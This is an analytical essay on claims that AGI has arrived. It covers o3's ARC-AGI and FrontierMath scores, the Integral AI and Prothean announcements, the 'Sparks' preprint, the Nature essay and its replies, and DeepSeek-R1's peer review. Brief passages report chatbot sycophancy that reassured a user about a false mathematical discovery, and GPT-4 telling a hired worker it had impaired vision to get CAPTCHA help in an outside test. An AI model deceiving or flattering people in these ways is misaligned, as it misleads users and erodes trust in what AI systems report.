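Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the non-profit that maintains the benchmark, ran the o3 tests itself, using 100 puzzles it had not published.

This was much better evidence than OpenAI's own FrontierMath score, though ARC Prize was not fully independent of the company. Its president, Greg Kamradt, announced the results on OpenAI's livestream and said the two organisations would work together on future benchmarks. OpenAI also chose the two levels of computing for the test. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level, which used about 172 times as much computing.

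| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2024 preview, lower computing | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 preview, higher computing | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, "high" setting | 60.8% | $0.50 |

The preview's costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold it. In April 2025, ARC Prize put them at $200 and $34,400 per puzzle, based on the price of an expensive earlier model. The lower figures in the table come from the current text of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which uses the price of a later model. Even at these lower estimates, running 100 puzzles at the higher level would have cost $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

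OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the test used different puzzles. But in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus complained that viewers of the livestream could easily have thought o3 took the test without training for it, as a person would. He also pointed out that OpenAI's graph left out stronger results from other groups, which made the advance look larger. He wanted a score for the same model without the special training, a test ARC Prize had not run. According to Marcus, Chollet agreed that this would have been the best test.

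ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium setting. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize refused to count this as a score because o3 tended to answer the easier puzzles first. It later obtained the 60.8% in the table.

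OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had less computing available and that the company had not trained it directly on the puzzles. These were good reasons for a large drop on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize itself had run both tests. At least the reduced computing probably applied to FrontierMath too, which makes it less likely that the gap there was a sign of cheating.

Even the 87.5% was poor evidence of AGI. ARC Prize noted that a large combination of programs from its own competition, each using little computing power, could score 81% on a similar private set, and nobody thought those programs were generally intelligent. Chollet wrote in the original analysis that passing ARC-AGI-1 "does not equate to achieving AGI". He expected a smart person to do the next version, ARC-AGI-2, almost perfectly and predicted that o3 might score under 30%, but the released model scored less than 3%.

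By late 2026 the leading models had long since overtaken o3 on both benchmarks, and Epoch had introduced a harder test of 68 unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, correcting most of those problems and removing the rest.

Some of the o3 answers marked wrong in 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been right. The errors in the answer key also provide another way to test the old suspicion that the model had memorised answers. A model that had memorised a faulty answer would repeat it, while one that solved the problem would usually give a different answer. OpenAI could still check this if it kept the December model's answers.

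### What disclosure rules would have required

Epoch released the FrontierMath paper as a preprint, so no conference or journal rules applied when it announced the benchmark. Such rules would have required Epoch to name its sponsor, but most would not have required it to disclose everything that mattered.

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts of interest, which VentureBeat reported was a first for the conference. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* covers outside support for any part of the work, including collecting data and evaluating models, so Epoch would have had to name OpenAI, but only in the final version of a paper. Naming OpenAI as a funder would not have revealed that it had the answers to the test.

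NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist, which it says covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. It rejects without review any paper that omits the checklist. A careful author might have mentioned OpenAI's access there, but the duty to name funders comes from the separate statement.

ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has a stricter rule. Authors must describe what part each funder played in designing the study, obtaining the data, analysing the results and approving the manuscript, and whether the funder had a say in submitting it. Epoch would have found it hard to describe OpenAI's part in obtaining the data without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems. This rule too applies only to the final version.

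Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks authors to disclose their interests when they submit a paper, so that editors can consider them. The committee also asks authors to describe the sponsor's role and warns them against agreements that limit their freedom to publish. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI without the company's permission, which would have been hard to reconcile with these rules.

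All of these rules are meant for readers of papers. They would not have helped the mathematicians, who needed to know about OpenAI's involvement before they wrote any problems. They also don't cover the livestream where most people heard about the 25% score. The most useful disclosure for a benchmark would be to state next to every score who paid for the test, who has the questions and answers, and who ran it.

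### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information. It also began contacting the FrontierMath contributors individually.

Epoch AI's results pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more, which includes a $70,000 grant for improvements to FrontierMath, made in March 2025 by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

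In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4. Epoch disclosed the payment next to the results and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, though Epoch noted that connection errors had affected eight of the 48 problems.

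## Integral AI and Prothean Systems, 2025: AGI announced by press release

Outsiders had tested o3, so critics could argue about its scores. In late 2025, two much smaller companies made larger claims with less evidence. Integral AI, a robotics startup in Tokyo, announced the "world's first AGI-capable model" in a press release that contained no test results. Prothean Systems announced that it had already gone beyond AGI. It reported a perfect benchmark score and a running time, and provided several formulas and instructions for checking its work.

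### What Integral announced

Integral's founders had better credentials than most people who claim to have built AGI. Jad Tarifi, the chief executive, has a doctorate in AI and started Google's first generative AI team in 2013. He founded the company in 2021 with Nima Asgharbeygi, another former Google researcher. Before any evidence is examined, their record makes the claim more credible than it would be from an unknown startup, but less credible than it would be from a leading laboratory.

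In the release, Integral AI defined AGI by three criteria and announced that it had successfully tested a model built to meet them:

- **Autonomous skill learning.** The system teaches itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar fields, "without pre-existing datasets or human intervention".
- **Safe and reliable mastery.** It learns "without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects".
- **Energy efficiency.** Learning a skill takes no more energy than a person would need to learn the same skill.

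The company added that robots had learned new skills in real-world settings without supervision. It did not name the robots or the skills, and gave no success rates or energy measurements.

"AGI-capable" could mean that the model is an AGI, or only that a larger version might become one. Tarifi called the model "still in its infancy" and wanted to scale it up, which suggests the second meaning. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, the podcast host Danaylov (2025) wrote that he had heard a credible claim that AGI may have arrived, "or at least the foundation of it". The arrival of AGI would be one of the most important events in history, but Webmind was already claiming roughly to have the foundation in 2001.

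Tarifi's design is a world model, a program that simulates its surroundings to predict the results of possible actions. Danaylov says the model plans, acts, turns the results into its own training data and then "dreams" to consolidate what it has learned. It supposedly does this without catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. That would have been an advance on the language models of 2025, which mostly stopped learning when their training ended.

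The public evidence consisted of a few demonstrations. A blog post, *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, describes three. In the first, a simulated agent explores an unfamiliar house, builds a map and answers questions such as whether somebody left a mug in the bedroom. It compares several routes in advance and takes the one most likely to settle the question. In the second, a program recognises an object from a few small patches of a picture. In the third, an agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, in which one bad push can make the level impossible many moves later. The agent at first searches slowly through possible moves, then gradually learns to choose good ones quickly.

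The same post points out that all three have precedents. In 2017, DeepMind used Sokoban to test an agent that simulated future moves, and published a full paper about it. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) reports that Tarifi claimed his model had started from nothing and reached professional-level strategy. This could be a respectable result if Integral published the levels, the number of attempts and the scores, but it would still cover only one puzzle game.

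### Can anyone measure the three criteria?

RoboHorizon is too generous in praising the criteria as strict and measurable, but it fairly complains that the company set the criteria itself and then announced that it had met them.

Energy is the easiest to measure, since a meter can do it, but it is hard to decide what to count. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so someone who learns to drive in 50 hours uses 1 kilowatt-hour. An AI chip drawing 700 watts would use that much in less than an hour and a half. But the learner has also spent perhaps 17 years learning to see, move and understand other people, which at 20 watts comes to about 3,000 kilowatt-hours. The machine's allowance therefore varies 3,000-fold depending on whether childhood counts. The release refers to the "total energy cost" of learning without specifying whether that includes childhood.

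Outsiders could test skill learning by choosing the skills after the model was finished. They would also need a record of its earlier training to tell whether a skill was new to it. This matters in practice because Integral's existing robotics platform used inherited skills and some human-guided learning, according to the company's announcement, *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025). The criterion also doesn't specify how many skills the system must learn, how well, or in how many attempts.

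The safety criterion is the vaguest. Blaze Media's *NO HANDS*, which otherwise mostly repeats the press release, says it is unclear what the risks or side effects might be. Read strictly, the criterion would fail any human cook who has burnt a pan. Yet any program would pass in a simulated warehouse, because nothing there can burn. A useful test would count accidents in a realistic setting. If a robot completed 300 learning sessions without an accident, a tester could be 95% confident that the accident rate was below about 1%. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free sessions.

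A system that met all three criteria might still be far from AGI, because none of them requires breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the versatility of a well-educated adult, whereas Integral asks only that learning be independent, safe and energy-efficient. A rat can learn its way around a new maze without a dataset or a teacher, usually without doing damage, and with much less energy than a person would use. Conversely, a machine that did every office job superbly would fail if training it took more energy than a person uses. The criteria are sensible goals for a robotics company and address real weaknesses of large language models, but they don't define general intelligence.

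### How researchers responded, and what came later

Hardly anyone responded to the announcement. According to *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, Tarifi's post announcing the model had about 565 views and six likes when a YouTube commentator covered it. No AI researcher seems to have published a test of the model or a detailed rebuttal. The company also does not appear to have released a paper, code, a benchmark score or an outside evaluation, then or in the year since.

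Researchers ignored the claim, but that is only weak evidence against it. They gain little by refuting a press release, and this one contained almost nothing to refute, so they would probably have ignored it even if the claim had been true.

The company's failure to offer a test matters more. Procgen, a free collection of video games, generates new levels automatically, so it can show whether an agent has learned to play or has only memorised levels. Integral could have reported its Procgen scores, the number of attempts and the electricity used without revealing anything about its design. It had a strong reason to do so, because it was looking for investors.

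The best later evidence is Lee's Bloomberg story of March 2026, *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo*. The company had 15 staff, had raised about $5.5 million and was seeking another $10 million. Since 2021 it had worked with Denso, a car-parts maker, on teaching industrial robots by having them observe demonstrations. This is useful work for a real customer, but demonstrations are the sort of human help that the first criterion rules out.

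Tarifi also told Bloomberg that "the next step" was for someone to ask a robot for something like a coffee and have the robot teach itself to make it. Three months earlier, the company had announced that robots were already learning new skills unsupervised. Both statements can be true if the earlier skills were much simpler, or if the new part was giving the instruction in words. Still, many readers of the release must have thought a robot that could do this already existed.

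The company also missed its deadline for Genesis, the robotics platform. In February 2025 it promised to launch Genesis to the public that year, but in March 2026 it was still planning to launch a Genesis model later in 2026. There has apparently been no news of a release since.

Tarifi argued that $10 million was enough to develop an algorithm, though far less than the large companies were spending. Lee quotes Danaylov, by then less enthusiastic, who called the claims "extremely bold" and said that a company that can't afford the existing approach has to invent another. This explains why Integral tried a different approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach worked.

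### Prothean's 400 tasks

Prothean called its system "Emergent General Intelligence" and claimed it had solved "all 400 tasks" of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds, or about two milliseconds per task. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles in the o3 test. The company invited researchers to verify the result, and Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer known for testing whether databases work as advertised, tried to do so on the blog Aphyr.

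In step 3 of its verification instructions, Prothean told researchers to download 400 ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks from an address that did not exist. The code they were supposed to run was also missing. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 public evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize (2025) lists two more sets of 120 that it does not publish. Prothean's white paper also asserted that no training data was available, but the benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks.

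The number may come from the original ARC-AGI, which had 400 public evaluation tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Prothean's broken link pointed towards that older benchmark, so an honest mix-up is possible. That would not make the claim convincing, because the answers to the older public tasks are also public, and a program that looked them up could score 100% in less than a second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that ARC Prize counts record scores only on the tasks it holds back, partly for this reason.

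Prothean could have asked for a proper test. Poetiq, another small AI company, had its result confirmed less than three weeks after announcing a record on 20 November 2025. The Decoder pointed out that the announced scores covered only public tasks, and that Poetiq had warned that many models do worse on the hidden ones. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that by 9 December ARC Prize had checked the system on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks and confirmed a score of 54%, up from the previous best of 45%. The system cost $30.57 per puzzle to run.

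### What the demonstration did

Prothean put a demonstration on its website, so anyone could read the code running in their browser and see what it sent, whereas Zach's users never saw the machine. Prothean advertised "no servers" and "zero uploads", but when Kingsbury typed in a question, the page sent two queries to Wikipedia and exchanged ten messages with Firebase, an online database service. Some of those messages wrote data to the database.

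Prothean described a compression system that passed text through nine stages, with names such as "Harmonic Resonance" and "Neural Synthesis". The demonstration made one call to a free compression library based on a method from 1984. The white paper gives a percentage reduction for each stage. These add up to 113%, which is impossible if they are all percentages of the original file. If each stage instead shrinks what the previous one left, 27% of the file remains, which is possible but unremarkable for text.

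"Guardian", supposedly a safeguard that kept the system aligned, searched for email addresses, card numbers, and words such as "password". An email address added one point to a threat score and a card number added three. Any score below five counted as safe, so a message containing both would pass.

The "semantic bridging" feature was supposed to connect two concepts by their meaning. It counted the letters in the two words and divided the last digit of the total by ten. "Doctor" and "nurse" have 11 letters, which gives a similarity of 0.1, while "doctor" and "rhubarb" have 13, which gives 0.3. The program then took three to five words from the top of a fixed list, so it reported that every pair of concepts had "system", "design" and "architecture" in common.

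Prothean could reply that the website was only a mock-up and that the real engine was private. A comment in the code does describe the similarity calculation as "simulated". This defence would explain the compression and the letter-counting, but the demonstration would then be worthless as evidence. It wouldn't explain the 400 tasks or the promise of no servers, which was about the demonstration itself.

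### Two formulas

The white paper's formulas don't depend on any hidden code, so anybody can check them with a calculator. One describes a "Radiant Data Tree", a structure in which each item, or node, branches from another. The formula for its depth is:

Depth(n) = φⁿ / √5, rounded to the nearest Fibonacci number

Here φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and Kingsbury takes n to be the number of nodes. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. For six nodes, φ⁶ is about 17.94, and dividing by √5 gives 8.02, which rounds to 8.

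The height of a tree is the number of steps from its root to its deepest node. A tree with six nodes has a height of at most five, and only if the nodes form a single chain. The formula gives it a height of eight, which would need at least nine nodes. For ten nodes the formula gives a height of 55, and for twenty it gives 6,765.

The formula is the standard one for the nth Fibonacci number. It could describe a possible tree if n meant something else, such as rounds of growth, but that tree would be a poor design for storing data. Programmers usually want trees to stay shallow so that they can reach any item in a few steps. A well-balanced tree with two branches at each node can hold a million items at a height of 19.

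The other formula that Kingsbury checked gives a "transcendence score", T, which was supposed to show how beautiful and capable the system was. It starts with a weighted average, S, of four components:

S = 0.2P + 0.3N + 0.25C + 0.25(1 − M)

T = S × φ mod 1

C stands for how well the system handles complexity, M for its memory compression ratio, N for "neural emergence" and P for the quality of its pattern recognition. All four run from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1, so if C, 1 − M, N and P are equal, S has the same value. "Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part.

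| C, 1 − M, N and P | Multiplied by φ | Transcendence score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.62 |

A system that improves from 0.60 to 0.65 on every component falls from nearly the top of the scale to nearly the bottom, and a perfect system scores worse than a mediocre one. Under a more charitable reading, "mod 1" applies to φ alone and the score rises steadily, but a perfect system still gets only 0.62.

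### The advantage of being vague

A competent person could do these checks in an afternoon with some programming and school mathematics. Nobody could check Integral's announcement in the same way, because it contains no number that could be wrong. Critics never had a chance to test Integral's claim, so the lack of a refutation doesn't make it more credible than Prothean's.

This gives companies an incentive to be vague, since publishing details risks embarrassment and they can keep raising money without them. Readers can reduce that incentive by counting missing details against a claim, at least when the company could easily have supplied them. Prothean apparently didn't test its own download link, but it deserves a little credit for making claims specific enough to be false.

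Refuting Prothean's evidence doesn't prove that it had no remarkable machine, but a company that had one would surely know how many tasks the machine had solved. Integral's claim should get a higher probability than Prothean's, because Integral's founders have relevant experience and a working relationship with Denso. That probability is still very low, and almost all of it comes from the founders' record rather than the announcement.

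### Discoveries made with a chatbot

Kingsbury concluded from the prose and the code's change history that large language models had written much of Prothean's material. This judgement about style doesn't show that anyone at the company was insincere. It is consistent with the material's errors, which include a plausible web address that leads to nothing and formulas that look like mathematics but don't make sense when numbers are put in.

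Chatbots readily produce text that sounds right whether or not it is true. They also tend to agree with their users. Kingsbury attributes this sycophancy to their design, their training and the profit in keeping people engaged. Someone with a half-formed idea can therefore get praise, equations and code for it within minutes. Kingsbury warns that even experts can persuade themselves that they have "awoken" a chatbot or made a scientific breakthrough, especially in AI. Kingsbury wrote publicly about Prothean because it seemed to be several people looking for investors, and would not have done so for one person in the same position.

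The New York Times described a similar case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no advanced training in mathematics, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he wrote to warn officials and security experts. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and its answers reassured him. He began to give up the belief after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which answered that it was almost certainly false.

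Reliable counts of how many such discoveries researchers receive are hard to find, presumably because most recipients delete the email. But chatbots have made a polished document weaker evidence of a real discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people with a real discovery could once produce a long white paper with equations and a working website, compared with one in twenty of the people who were mistaken. Such a package would have had a likelihood ratio of 10. If chatbots let nine in ten of both groups produce it, the ratio falls to 1, and the package no longer helps a reader distinguish real discoveries from mistaken ones.

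The use of a chatbot doesn't refute a discovery either, since AI has helped produce real ones. But a chatbot can write another page in seconds, and a specialist may need an hour to check it, so specialists can reasonably expect claimants to do the first checks themselves. Claimants can put numbers into every formula, and give the paper to a different chatbot that has no memory of the earlier conversations, telling it that a rival wrote the paper. They can also ask a friend to follow the verification instructions on another computer, which would have shown Prothean that its instructions couldn't be followed past step 3.

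## Papers that say AGI has arrived, 2023–2026

In March 2023, fourteen Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model, could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI. In February 2026, four professors argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already existed. Neither piece was a peer-reviewed research paper.

### "Sparks", 2023

For their 155-page preprint, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and his Microsoft colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't use. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-4 a week before the preprint appeared, but it had trained the public version further, partly to make it safer. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had already built GPT-4 into its search engine, so the researchers had a conflict of interest.

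"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research, used a 1994 definition by 52 psychologists, which described intelligence as a general ability that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly. The researchers didn't know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so they assumed it might have seen every existing benchmark and mostly invented their own tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, and got a crude but recognisable animal. To check that GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing a drawing from its training data, they deleted the code for the horn, shuffled the rest and asked it to put the horn back, which it did. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top.

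"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on new tasks, which was a sensible way to avoid memorised answers. But the paper often showed a single answer without reporting how reliably GPT-4 gave similar ones, and readers saw only the examples the researchers had chosen. The researchers conceded that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. Gary Marcus objected that nobody could judge the results properly without knowing the training data.

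Outsiders also could not repeat the tests on the same model. Bubeck said in a talk that GPT-4's drawings of unicorns got worse as OpenAI trained it to be safer. A reader who got a bad drawing from the public version therefore learned little about the early version.

One of the less famous observations held up well. When GPT-4 had to answer sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 immediately, it got only 58% right, even with single-digit numbers. When told to write out the steps first, it got every sum right with numbers up to 40, and 90% with numbers up to 200. The researchers concluded that the model was bad at planning ahead and needed something like slow thinking. OpenAI and others later trained models to reason at length before answering, with large gains in mathematics and programming.

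The claim about AGI in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" held up less well, though "sparks" was a fair word for what GPT-4 could do. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27% on their test of whether a system matches a well-educated adult, less than half of GPT-5's score.

### The essay in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real competence within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or to surpass people. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

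They then collect evidence in three tiers, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because hardly any humans achieve it. They judge that the best language models have passed the first two.

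For the first tier, Johnson mentions a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%. That result depended heavily on the experimenters' instructions to play a particular character. Without them, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human only 36% of the time.

The second tier is stronger evidence, but it covers only part of the definition, because success on a list of very hard tasks isn't evidence that models can do easier tasks left off the list. Remembering what happened at work last week is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do, but Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

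Chen and colleagues reply that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is true, but we already know a lot about people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also find the ear in a picture of an animal. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor described models that drew a good possum but placed the labels for its body parts almost at random. Another expected engineers to fix this within three years, which seems likely, but the example shows why a medal is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person.

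Chen and colleagues also answer a series of standard objections:

- **Models make things up.** So do people, who have false memories and state them confidently.
- **Models have no body.** Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- **Models don't set their own goals.** An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation.
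- **Models need far more examples than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

The answer about chess works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but it fails under the definition in "Sparks", which includes learning quickly. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, several philosophers also found the answers hasty. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that comparing a model to an oracle does not address this. Daniel Story noticed that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls expecting a body a human-centred bias. Limiting the definition to tasks that need no movement would answer Story's objection, though critics could then say that the limit was chosen to suit the machines.

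Tim Maudlin's objection on the same site is more fundamental. He argues that a big enough table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table is impossible to build, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because the example proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but good answers to new questions can still be strong evidence of intelligence, since memorised replies can't explain them all.

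The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the essay for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. This matters because many people mean much more by "AGI", and readers who accept the term "general intelligence" may not realise how much more.

### Was the essay peer reviewed?

According to Johnson, *Nature* invited the essay as a Comment. The medical database PubMed classifies it as "News". *Other submitted material*, a *Nature* author guide archived in 2009, describes the equivalent section as commissioned and "often provocative" expert opinion. It specifies peer review for several other kinds of article but not for this one. The sister journal *Nature Energy* currently lets editors decide whether to have Comments reviewed, according to its *Content Types*.

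*Nature*'s editors may have consulted specialists about the essay, but the format does not require it, and there is no public sign that they did. Martin Peterson, a philosopher who found the essay fairly convincing, reminded Daily Nous readers that it was not a peer-reviewed paper. The lack of peer review doesn't make the argument worse, since anybody can follow it. But publication in *Nature* usually suggests that referees have checked the evidence, and here it means that editors thought the opinion worth printing.

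### The replies

*Nature* printed a short reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), as a letter, another format that doesn't normally go through peer review. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good test results with flexible competence. They argue that developers train models on material close to the tests, and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly.

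They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more relevant experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but people became less confident or withheld judgement when there was little evidence. The models' answers tended to remain confident even when the input included a warning that the evidence was uncertain. This is good evidence of a practical weakness, at least in the models tested, and researchers can repeat the test on newer ones.

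The economic evidence is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 studies are too old to be good evidence about the models of 2026, and companies can be slow to reorganise around a useful technology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object when others define AGI by its economic value, so by their own reasoning low economic value shouldn't count for much.

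They also charge that enthusiasts have redefined AGI. They say its meaning was broadly stable for years, and cite Legg and Hutter's emphasis on achieving goals in many environments. Early researchers did stress adapting to new situations, which a fixed set of exam questions hardly tests. But Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so it can't show that current models fall short of AGI. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI is here, makes the opposite accusation against Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It says that he helped write one definition of AGI and then moved on to ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

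A second letter, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), argues instead that we know language models produce their answers by predicting text, so we don't need intelligence to explain them. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. Vannacci says AGI is still possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, because a complete account of how a machine works will always explain what it does. People would fail the same test if neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain works.

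Chen and colleagues do not seem to have published a rejoinder in *Nature*.

### How much could more data settle?

Further tests could settle much of the practical disagreement. Researchers could reword questions, remove essential information or change the goal halfway through, and test whether a model still succeeds. They should give the same altered tasks to people, who also make mistakes when a familiar problem changes. They could also put a model in an unfamiliar job for a month and check whether it improves.

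Researchers could also use data to test whether a high score in one area predicts high scores in others. Krakauer found that a single common factor explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. If this is right, abilities are less closely correlated in newer models, and an olympiad medal is becoming weaker evidence of general competence. The later group had only four models, though, so the evidence for this is weak. Krakauer also describes an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who preferred to call the common factor "achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

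*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores can't establish general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test everything it requires. Better benchmarks could partly fix this, but no benchmark can show whether an intelligent system must have a body, choose its own goals or think as people do. So Chen and Maudlin could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the machine was intelligent.

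### Peer review of DeepSeek-R1

A language model, DeepSeek's R1, had already been through full peer review at *Nature*, though its developers did not claim it was AGI. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company trained the model to reason. DeepSeek had it try each problem several times and rewarded the attempts that reached the right answer, instead of training it to copy reasoning that people had selected.

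Eight specialists reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded by describing the model in less human terms and adding details about its safety and the kinds of data used to train it. It also added results on benchmarks released after R1, which the model could not have memorised. The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 as $294,000. That excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had already spent on the model R1 was built from, so $294,000 was about 5% of the total.

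The reviewers also raised a suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that the underlying model had been trained on web data, which includes text written by AI. The reviewers couldn't check this because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the method worked without such copying.

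*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critique of DeepSeek's published R1 paper as still too vague about its data and too hard to reproduce. But readers can see what the reviewers asked, because *Nature* released their reports and DeepSeek's answers. The journal had made such releases standard for all newly submitted research papers three months before the R1 paper appeared, as it announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025).

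In *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), Nature's editors used R1's publication to invite other companies to submit their models. They argue that independent review helps restrain hype and stops developers from choosing only the benchmarks on which their models do well.

### Why laboratories publish system cards instead

AI laboratories usually announce a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, alongside a technical report that omitted the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving these out.

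The companies' best argument for not waiting for peer review is speed. DeepSeek posted its R1 preprint in January 2025 and submitted the paper to *Nature* in February, but the journal didn't publish the final version until September. By then OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5, and DeepSeek had updated R1. Customers and regulators need information on the day a model comes out, which a system card can provide. The delay is much less of a problem for a claim of AGI, which would still be worth checking eight months later.

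Secrecy is a weaker argument, because a company can submit a model for review without releasing it. *Nature*'s editors pointed out that Google had already published a peer-reviewed paper in the journal about a medical language model that it kept private.

Anyone could download R1, so reviewers could run it themselves. To review a private model, they would need the developer to provide a fixed version, enough computing time and a promise not to watch what they typed. Many of the best-qualified reviewers also work for competitors. A developer's own staff don't have these problems, and they sometimes report embarrassing results. GPT-4's system card describes an outside group's test in which the model told a hired worker that it had impaired vision, to get help with a CAPTCHA.

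The developer decides what goes into a system card and can leave out a test that went badly. Independent evaluators can check particular scores within days, as Epoch did with o3, so a company can get outside checking without waiting for a journal's review.

### What do researchers believe?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report with a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of whom worked in universities. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the respondents were volunteers, so the error could be much larger.

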